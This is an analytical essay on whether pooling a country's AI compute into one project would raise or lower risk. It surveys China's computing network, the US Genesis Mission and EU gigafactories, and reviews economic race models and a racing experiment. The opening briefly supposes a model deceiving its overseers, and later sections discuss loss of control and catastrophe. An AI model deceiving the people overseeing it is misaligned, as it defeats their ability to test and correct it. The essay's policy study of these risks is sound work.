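One way a pooled project could use its advantage is to go straight to the largest run it can manage. At the normal rate of growth, a run 400 times the size of Grok 4's would come after almost four years of smaller runs, and people would learn what each new generation can do and some of what goes wrong with it. A project that made the jump in one step would skip those smaller runs. Its safety tests would have been developed on much weaker models, and its own staff might be unable to tell whether the new model was deceiving them.

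Sudden jumps happen without pooling too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that the model represented more than eight months of progress in two months, though Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Keeping the companies separate therefore doesn't guarantee gradual progress, but if one of five companies jumps ahead, the other four can study the advance and perhaps catch up.

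The smaller runs that a cautious project would need take little time. If the full run takes the whole fleet 100 days, a run a tenth of the size takes about ten days and one a hundredth of the size takes one day. Most of the delay comes from studying the results, and a project in a hurry would be tempted to cut that study short.

The better use of this advantage is to delay the largest training run. If pooling made that run possible ten months sooner and the project spent all ten months on safety, the run would still happen no later than the companies' largest run would have without pooling. Meanwhile, the project could use its chips to test models, look for ways to control them or, as the Institute for Progress suggests, make society more resilient.

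Ten months may overstate the time gained by pooling. If better algorithms help as much each year as a fivefold increase in compute, a 3.5-fold gain in compute would be worth a little under five months of overall progress. Sharing the companies' secrets might add to this, but a slow merger could eliminate the gain entirely.

Waiting also postpones some of the risk. If a developer holds back while its methods improve or its stock of chips grows, it can make very fast progress once the restraint ends, and so can a thief who steals the unused methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this built-up potential an overhang. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a project whose own stock grew at that rate during a one-year pause would end the pause with three times as much compute. Larsen and colleagues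 think a delay is still worth having unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They also think the jump may never come if the limit lasts or rises gradually.

Increasing the size of training runs gradually takes discipline, and in a pooled project that discipline would depend on very few people. The project's leaders could move every chip from safety work back to capabilities research by changing their own policy, perhaps after a report that China was catching up. Five companies under a legal cap would need the government to change the cap before they could exceed it.

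## What state compute programmes have pooled so far

Several governments run large programmes to build or share AI compute, which officials sometimes describe as pooling. How closely a programme resembles a single national project depends on who owns the chips, who decides what to train on them, and whether anyone has used them to train a frontier model. China has the most ambitious programme. The United States has brought its frontier companies into a scientific programme, and the European Union has planned large shared data centres. None of these governments has used its programme to train a frontier model of its own.

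### China's national computing network

China's leaders want computing to become a utility like water or electricity. In April 2026 they made a national computing network one of six infrastructure networks to build by 2030. *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes eight national hubs, ten clusters and three zones where data centres and power supply are planned together. A national platform is supposed to "centrally pool the nation's computing resources" by connecting the platforms of 31 provinces and regions.

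The platform works as a marketplace. According to Xinhua, it has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers. An official construction plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, describes how the network's regional and industry nodes should work. Providers register their computing capacity and receive an identifying code for it. The node then lists the capacity, handles the sale and sends the customer's task to a suitable data centre. The providers keep their chips, and the customers decide what to run on them.

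People's Daily (2026) explains that the network moves data and tasks between sites, because computing power itself can't be sent down a cable. A product manager at China Mobile, a state telecoms company, told the paper that each task has to go to a site that suits its urgency, budget and chip requirements. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital in Hubei province gets an AI analysis of a scan in under ten seconds. A frontier training run, by contrast, would keep a whole data centre busy for months.

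Training one model across several of the hubs would be much harder. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, has cut the delay between hubs to under 20 milliseconds, but the main obstacle is the volume of data. Each link in Epoch AI's plan for 23 American sites would have to carry 6 million gigabits a second, which would take 15,000 of the 400-gigabit-a-second channels China is still installing. The financial website CFi.CN's *算力网加速统一调度 万亿投资激活全链协同* (2026) puts coverage of those channels at only 35.7%. Even a model with 1 trillion weights, 1/72 the size of the one in Epoch AI's plan, would need about 200 channels per link if the sites exchanged updates as often.

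This could change. Yicai's *三部门：优化算力资源供给 构建“枢纽—区域—边缘”多层级算力设施架构* (2026) reports that in late November three ministries published a plan that promotes ways for computers at distant sites to read each other's memory directly. That would be useful for joint training, though it has many other uses.

Xinhua put China's total AI computing capacity in June 2026 at 2,185 quintillion operations a second, up 177% in a year. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 2.2 million H100s. It equals half as many if it counts 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s six months earlier. The Chinese total also includes old, unreliable and idle chips.

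### The idle data centres

Much of the network's purpose is to find uses for data centres that China has already built. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to move data processing from the crowded east to western regions with cheap electricity, and local governments rushed to build data centres. By 2023 China had 633 large data centres, 60 AI computing centres and 14 national supercomputing centres, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

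The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that some AI computing centres used less than 30% of their capacity, even though Chinese companies badly wanted compute. Some of the centres had outdated Nvidia chips or Chinese chips that kept failing. Others were too small and too far apart to be much use to companies training large models.

Better scheduling can solve part of this. A Chinese newspaper feature, *织就算力一张网* (2026), quotes Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of the computer maker Sugon's business in Henan province, as saying that shifting work between centres and smoothing out peaks in demand raised use across the network from under 50% to full capacity. Doing the same nationwide would add about as much usable compute as doubling the number of chips. But Sugon has an interest in making the system look good, and scheduling can't make a faulty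 chip reliable or turn a hundred small sites into one big cluster.

The central government has also started to limit data centre construction. The Commission's staff cite reports that it barred local governments and state-owned companies from building small data centres, required approval for medium-sized ones and restricted large ones to the national hubs. Projects outside the hubs lose their subsidies and access to the electricity grid. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China connects these policies to American export controls. The plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, aims to get more out of the chips China already has, because it can't easily buy better ones.

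The idle data centres came from many local governments building separately with public support, so they are weak evidence against national projects. A single project would at least have put the chips in fewer places. The episode does show that a state can influence compute without pooling it.

China's national monitoring and scheduling platform may be more useful for a future national project than the marketplace is. CFi.CN reports that about 60% of the country's AI compute is connected to the platform. A government that wanted to requisition chips would first need to know where they were and how busy they were, and China's government is collecting that information through the platform.

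China's government is still far from being able to direct all this compute. At a June press conference reported in *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026), NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that the technology and procedures for monitoring and scheduling still needed breakthroughs. Li also said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network. The three ministries' November plan still listed a unified national scheduling platform as something to build.

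### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on connected data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them. At least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would have to come from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital.

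This would give the state much more control over compute than the marketplace does. But Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and they said the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already given the 2 trillion yuan figure, which headlines presented as a new Chinese spending plan, in January 2025. It was a projection of the total investment their infrastructure guidelines would bring about, not a government budget. Trivium China also calls the sum "peanuts". It comes to about $60 billion a year, while the American hyperscalers were on course to spend $760 billion in 2026.

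In late August the NDRC was still working out how to pay for all six infrastructure networks, which it expected to attract 25 trillion yuan over five years, according to Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026). The analysts whose research CFi.CN summarised in November expected companies to make most of the new investment in the computing network. This appears to conflict with Bloomberg's account of a plan funded mainly by the state, but the analysts were probably counting China Mobile and the other state telecoms firms as companies.

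The 80% requirement could make the network less useful for frontier training by leaving the state with many chips that its best developers would rather not train on. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce about 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented.

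Developers in China may have little choice but to use domestic chips, and those chips may already be good enough. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If Meituan is right, domestic chips can train a large model, though perhaps at a higher cost.

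### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Official totals give little information about how much compute China has in any one place. Huawei has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute, or 7% as much as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

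Cottier and Bye started their estimate with satellite photographs. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a building show roughly how much computing equipment it could hold. Cottier and Bye found four buildings with enough cooling for AI and a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and water vapour suggested that three were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, allowing four months between sale and installation. This gave them about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones.

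Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after Huawei opens two more buildings, so the gap won't close soon.

Huawei owns the chips, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different users. The area also has a public platform, pictured in People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), that monitors computing across the Horinger cluster and assigns work to it. So a company can own the data centre while a public platform helps to find work for it.

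Horinger's cost also gives a rough idea of what 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) could buy. Epoch AI estimates that the campus cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 for each H100-equivalent. At that price, 2 trillion yuan would buy about 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped more than half that many to Google in one quarter of 2026. Chips will get cheaper over five years, but some of the money would go on cables and other equipment.

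### Competing developers on state-backed infrastructure

China's compute is more state-directed than America's, but the companies that use it still compete. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan each develop their own models. Bloomberg reports that the 2 trillion yuan doesn't include what Alibaba and Tencent spend on data centres, and that nobody has explained how the national network would work alongside theirs. An official action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to connect China's "public" compute by 2028. "Public" seems to mean capacity offered to outside customers, which would exclude chips a company keeps for its own research.

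China's compute is therefore only partly concentrated under the state. The state chooses where large data centres go, pays for some of them and is learning to steer work between them, but it hasn't merged the developers or told them to combine their chips for one training run. If Chinese models turned out to be safer or more dangerous than American ones, it would be hard to tell whether the reason was state direction, competition, Chinese law or a shortage of good chips.

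The Chinese state could go further, because it controls the telecoms companies that would operate much of the new infrastructure, and Chinese companies have fewer ways than American ones to resist an order in court. If it decided to pool the country's compute, it would probably meet less opposition than the US government would. It would also gain a lot, since the country's chips are scattered. Cottier and Bye's figures imply that only about a ninth of Huawei's 910C chips were at Horinger in August, and they found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

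### The Genesis Mission

America's main state programme, the Genesis Mission, is for science. The White House announced it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. Zhang (2026) says in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page updated since the launch, describes a single system that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI.

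Frontier companies contribute to state compute programmes without handing over their chips. In October 2026, 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia offered $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. A compute credit lets a research team use a company's computers up to a certain value. The company still owns the computers and can use the rest of them to compete with the other members.

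The amount is also small by the standards of frontier AI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so $2.4 billion would cover about three weeks of its spending. The credits also have to support 297 projects in the first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). An equal split would give each project about $8 million for both compute and tools.

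The department decides which projects to support, and research teams decide how to carry them out. Wilkinson reports that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 team awards. Large teams had to include a private partner. This arrangement gives the department no say in what OpenAI or Anthropic trains next, though the US government has other ways to influence when they release a model.

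The department will have some big machines at its own laboratories. In October 2025 it announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help it build Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Cottier and Bye rate the B200 and B300, two chips of that generation, at about 2.5 H100s each, so Solstice would be equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s. That would give it three times the compute of Horinger but less than a quarter that of Colossus 2.

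Genesis's future isn't yet secure. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs it, told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026) that Congress needed to spend more on research and write the mission into law if it was to last. Zhang reports that he has also had to answer claims that his office was taking money from other research to fund it. A programme that has to defend its budget like this is far from having the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend.

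Genesis could still make a merger easier later, because officials and companies are getting used to working together through the consortium. But for now it is the looser kind of public-private partnership, and the companies are still rivals.

### Europe's gigafactories

Europe started with much less private compute. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It later spoke of building up to five. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, compared the idea to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund and share.

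The gigafactories would be joint ventures between public bodies and private investors. European researchers and companies of all sizes could use them. The EU already shares supercomputers in a similar way. Teams apply for time, and successful applicants run their own projects. This pools money and access across countries, but nobody uses all the machines to train one official European model.

Five gigafactories with Blackwell-class chips would together have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. That is close to what Colossus 2 has on one site and less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The gigafactories would also be in different places, probably under different owners. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 proposals covering 16 countries, far more than it could support. Each government would like its own site, so the EU will find it politically difficult to put most of the chips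 in one place, even if engineers think that would be best.

CERN is therefore a better comparison for how the gigafactories are funded than for how they are controlled. MacAskill's international AGI project would also share costs among allies, but unlike the gigafactories, it would ban frontier training outside the project and let its members vote on major decisions.

### How close these programmes come to a frontier project

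The state-backed machines are big enough for serious training runs. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier one for American fleets.

| Site or fleet | H100-equivalents | Largest 100-day run | Multiple of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, autumn 2026 | 81,000 | 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 |
| Solstice, as announced | 250,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.4 |
| One gigafactory with Blackwell-class chips | 250,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.4 |
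| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 15 |
| All AI compute in China, June 2026 | 2.2 million | 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 30 |

If Huawei's customers gave up the whole Horinger campus, it could match the largest training run Epoch AI knows of in about three months using 8-bit numbers, or about six using 16-bit numbers, which may suit Huawei's chips better. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, larger than those behind most of the Claude models released in 2026, would take about 18 days with 8-bit numbers or 36 with 16-bit ones. So a shortage of chips doesn't fully explain why governments haven't trained frontier models. They would also need the researchers and methods, which are mostly inside private companies, and they would have to take a large machine away from hundreds of other projects.

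The last row is much less realistic than the others, because it includes chips that are idle because they don't work well and assumes that China could use all its data centres for one training run. But it suggests why full pooling might appeal to Beijing more than the present marketplace does.

These programmes are reasonable evidence that governments can pool money, sites, electricity and access to computers while leaving developers separate. They also show that compute is hard to concentrate even with public money, because provinces and countries each want their own data centre. It therefore seems fairly unlikely that a country would drift into a single national project by accident. The programmes are weaker evidence of what a government would do in an emergency, because in peacetime Washington has had little reason to seize chips from companies that are already buying them as fast as they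 can.

The programmes so far provide almost no evidence about the dangers of a pooled project. No government has merged rival research teams, so we don't know whether staff would raise concerns more or less freely afterwards. No state has had sole control of the best model either, so we don't know whether officials would share it, hide it or use it against their opponents. Even security is mostly untested, because the programmes run shared scientific computers that admit outside users, whom a secret AGI project would keep out. The managers of Genesis haven't had to decide whether to miss a deadline because of a worrying safety test on a frontier model, since the companies make that decision before scientists get to use the model.

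## Do more competing developers mean less safety?

Economists have used mathematical models to study whether competition makes AI developers less careful, and a few researchers have had people and language models play simplified races. In most of the mathematical models, more competitors mean more danger. But the reason differs from model to model, and in one model two competitors are more dangerous than ten.

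### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI, which several later researchers have used or extended. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus its safety, finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner builds an AI, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

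A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how able it or its rivals are. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*es*/μ. The cost is an extra probability ε of disaster, but the team only causes that disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when

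*s* = μ/(*en*),

and if that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding a team doesn't make it any more rewarding to cut corners. It makes cutting corners cheaper, because each team is less likely to be the one that causes the disaster.

The formula depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so merging four teams into two would achieve nothing if enmity between the remaining two were twice as high. This matters for a national project because a merger that ended commercial rivalry at home might also start a more hostile contest with another country.

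Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with *e* = 0.5. A team that skips every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in ability when μ is 1, but for only a fifth of that gap when μ is 5.

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
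|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own ability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When shortcuts matter a lot, five teams are more likely to cause a disaster than two, whatever they know about each other's ability. When ability matters more, the effect of adding teams depends on what they know. If each team knows only its own ability, five teams are less likely to cause a disaster, because a team takes risks if it is weak and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If everyone's ability is public, five teams are more likely to cause one, because the leader takes risks when the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often with five teams.

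The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability. This seems to be an argument against the transparency that Amodei wants, and it conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden models make restraint harder to sustain. The main difference is that teams in the older model choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can see a rival speeding up and respond. Frontier developers release several models a year, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to their situation.

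In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because rivals are the only reason to hurry. So the model can't show that a national project would be careful, since it leaves out impatient officials and budgets that might run out.

Reducing enmity may work better than reducing the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to give part of its prize to good causes, which makes losing less painful. With three teams that know everyone's ability, *e* = 0.8 and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 69%. Merging two of the teams would reduce it to 59%. If all three stayed separate but pledged half the prize to causes they valued 80% as much as keeping the money, the risk would fall to 49%. The pledge would be hard to enforce, since a company that won the race might be powerful enough to ignore it.

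### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

These teams have no budgets, so the model shows little about what happens when compute changes hands. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe.

If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Of the cases in these models, this is the closest to the choice between pooling a country's compute and leaving it with several companies, because only the number of owners changes.

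There is also a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. Above it, AGI is so likely to end badly that reaching it has a negative expected value even for the firms, but they race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. The economists think this could be why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions to go faster.

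Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also reduces the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they can do more safety work, but it increases the risk when there are more. Cutting every firm's compute is therefore not always safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Nobody knows whether the real AI industry is above or below the critical number, so it is hard to say which policy is right for it now.

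The economists also find that a cautious public project can help by offering a safer way to reach AGI and encouraging the private firms to be more careful. But this project is an extra competitor, and it helps because it puts safety first. A programme dedicated to racing, like the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended, might have the opposite effect. None of these models includes a state taking over the developers' compute.

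A year earlier, one of the three economists had published a model in which each competitor beyond the second makes the race safer. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. That point is the same for all developers, so the risk depends only on the least restricted AI. A single developer would be fairly careful, and the danger is greatest with two.

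The reason is that when two developers are evenly matched, loosening the restrictions slightly can change who wins, while among ten it makes less difference. The pressure to be reckless is proportional to

(*N* − 1)*w* / (*N*(*N* + *w*)),

where *N* is the number of developers and *w* is how much the keenest developer values winning, compared with how much it would lose in a catastrophe. With *w* = 0.1, this comes to 0.024 for two developers, 0.016 for five and 0.009 for ten. If winning is worth as much as a catastrophe would cost, two and three developers are equally dangerous. If it is worth ten times as much, five are worse than two. So the result needs developers who fear a catastrophe more than they want to win.

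The result also assumes that an added developer brings no danger of its own. That would be right if every project had the same flaw and would fail at the same point. If failures are at least partly independent, each new project adds another chance of failure, like another draw from Scher's urn, and this added risk could easily outweigh the benefit of weaker pressure on each developer.

Still, in Polborn's model, every developer ends up in equilibrium as reckless as the keenest one is willing to be. A merger of two careful developers that left out the keenest one would reduce the number of competitors without removing the problem, and by the model's formula could make it slightly worse.

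Competition can also improve safety when customers care about the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which use it in their products. The risks include toxic output, misinformation and malicious use. Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because others get part of the benefit.

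A company can win customers with a chatbot that doesn't insult them. Protection from loss of control is harder to sell, because a careful company's customers would suffer as much as anyone else if a rival's model caused a catastrophe. Competition could therefore push the same companies to reduce everyday harms while they weaken their protections against catastrophic ones.

### How much one more company adds

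Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. A company that chooses a higher share reaches the end of the period sooner but has less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe at any company destroys all of them. Otherwise, each company has a business worth *B*, and one also wins a commercial prize worth Π.

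Suppose there are three equal companies, and one speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. It gains in two ways. First, it gets its money a month sooner, which is worth *r*, the monthly discount rate. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%.

Second, it is more likely to win the prize. The letter κ stands for how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, each month of lead improves a company's odds against each rival by about 8%, so its chance of winning rises from 33.3% to about 35%. The prize is worth 3*B*, so the company could already expect *B* from its chance at the prize and *B* from its ordinary business. An extra 1.67 percentage points of a 3*B* prize is worth 0.05*B*, or 2.5% of that total. With any number of companies *N*, this gain is

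κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*,

where π is the prize's share of everything the industry would be worth at the end, Π/(Π + *NB*).

The cost of finishing earlier is extra danger. Gan measures it with *V*, the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove if every company delayed. Hazard here is the chance of catastrophe per month, added up over the whole period, and a small increase in it reduces the chance of survival by about the same percentage. One company speeding up by a month adds only *V*/*N*, because the other companies' AI is no more dangerous than before. The company stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

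*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the amount of hazard that a month of delay has to remove before a racing company will accept the delay. For three companies, it is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

Delay would be much easier to justify under a rule that set the same research share for every company. All the companies would finish together, so nobody's chance of the prize would change, and the industry would count the whole hazard instead of a third of it. The condition would become *V* = *r*, and a month of delay would be worthwhile if it removed just 0.25%.

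| | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing companies | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing companies | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In the four-company race, all compute except the 5% that Gan sets aside for safety goes into research. Adding a fifth company makes no difference in the model because there is no compute left to move into research.

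### What the numbers depend on

The three-company row is an input. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from Lifland and colleagues' worked example, where they were themselves judgments. He assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on research and chose κ to produce that share. He also assumed that the prize is half of the industry's final value, that 5% of compute goes to safety, and that compute doubles every six months. The other rows show what follows if all of this is right.

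The value of coming first seems to matter about as much as the number of competitors. If a head start counted for half as much, the risk of catastrophe with three companies would be 49%, slightly below the 53% for two companies when a head start counts in full. A government could perhaps reduce the risk as much by making it easier for customers to switch to a later model as by forcing a merger.

In Gan's model, each added company brings its own compute, so an industry with four companies has a third more chips than one with three. His figures therefore aren't estimates of what would happen if a country pooled the chips it already has. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, divide a fixed supply of compute.

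Gan also assumes that each company's AI is less hazardous when there are more companies, so that the total hazard at any given research share stays the same. This separates the effect of competition from the effect of having a larger number of dangerous projects. If each company's hazard stayed the same however many there were, the prize would add 7.5% to the hurdle with three companies, 7.2% with four and 6.8% with five, so each company would hurry a little less. In Gan's calculations, which go up to five companies, the total risk still rises with each added company because more projects could fail.

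The results change a lot if AI is less dangerous than Lifland and colleagues think. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25%, a common rule reduces it to 4%, so the possible benefit is 21 percentage points instead of 69. Competition for the prize also explains less of the difference. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience alone would explain why companies in the model spend half their compute on research, when each counts only a third of the danger it creates. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan replies that his figure should be higher because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. But anyone who accepts the surveys has little reason to blame competition for the speed.

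### A single developer in the same model

If *N* is 1, the condition becomes *V* = *r*, the same as for a common rule. A single developer with Gan's discount rate and no rivals would therefore also take 69 months, with a 6% risk. Merging all the developers would be as safe as binding them with a common rule, as long as the merged developer had the same discount rate as the one used to set the rule.

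Pooling compute could lead to either the slowest or the fastest takeoff in Gan's model, depending on what the project's leaders wanted. A project that combined the compute of three companies and spent half of it on research would finish in about 12½ months by Gan's formula for arrival dates, sooner than the four-company race. Patient leaders could avoid this faster takeoff by spending only a sixth of the project's compute on research. The model doesn't include a foreign rival, state ownership or officials with deadlines, so it can't show which outcome is more likely.

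The common rule helps less under a realistic time limit. Spending 0.06% of compute on capability research for almost six years is close to a ban. Compute would grow nearly 3,000-fold in that time, so by the end even 0.06% would be more than the entire original stock. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the risk would still be 47%, only slightly lower than with two racing companies. A short common slowdown might therefore reduce risk about as much as going from three competitors to two. The much larger reduction requires governments to hold companies back for years.

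A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. Gan finds that if one of the three companies cut its research share to 0.06%, the others would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve at the same share. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the other model, in which rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down, possibly leaving everyone better off. In Gan's model, however, rivals would respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize were small compared with the companies' ordinary business.

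In Gan's model, requiring more safety work also leaves most of the risk in place. If every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. Gan applies this to the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees but doesn't limit speed, so in his model it can reduce the risk without slowing the race. He doesn't model how well the audits would work.

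### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows companies as much as a common rule does. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier, and research would no longer improve any one company's chance of winning the prize. One company's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each company would then face the same trade-off as the whole industry, and the condition would again be *V* = *r*.

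This would end the race while keeping the competitors, which would appeal to anyone who wants several developers to watch each other. But companies would have to publish all their research immediately. If they could wait a few months, they would have a head start for that long, and if they could keep some research private, they would have a reason to move their best work there. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, could also read the findings.

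Domestic newcomers are another problem. The model assumes a fixed number of companies, but Kaplan's figures suggest that many organisations already have enough chips to train a frontier model and mainly lack the methods. Publishing the methods could turn a race among a few companies into one among dozens, some of which might keep their own findings secret.

### How people behave in a simplified race

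Economists' models assume that companies calculate their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played the role of a company in a race against one other player. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

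The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 for a tie. But a player who won or tied could lose everything, and the risk depended on how often they had played Unsafe. It was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who had played Unsafe in every round, and half that for someone who had played it in half the rounds.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The researchers later added the 10% group, whose players chose Unsafe more often by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. One caption in the paper reverses this result, but the test statistics and regressions both show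 more Unsafe choices in the 10% group.

The prize may explain why the higher risks had so little effect. Two players who both chose Safe for nine rounds could expect 59 units each. If one switched to Unsafe for a single round, that player would win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it even in the 90% group, and could expect about 99 units. The same incentive, a large gain from a small lead at little risk, produces most of the hurdle in Gan's model.

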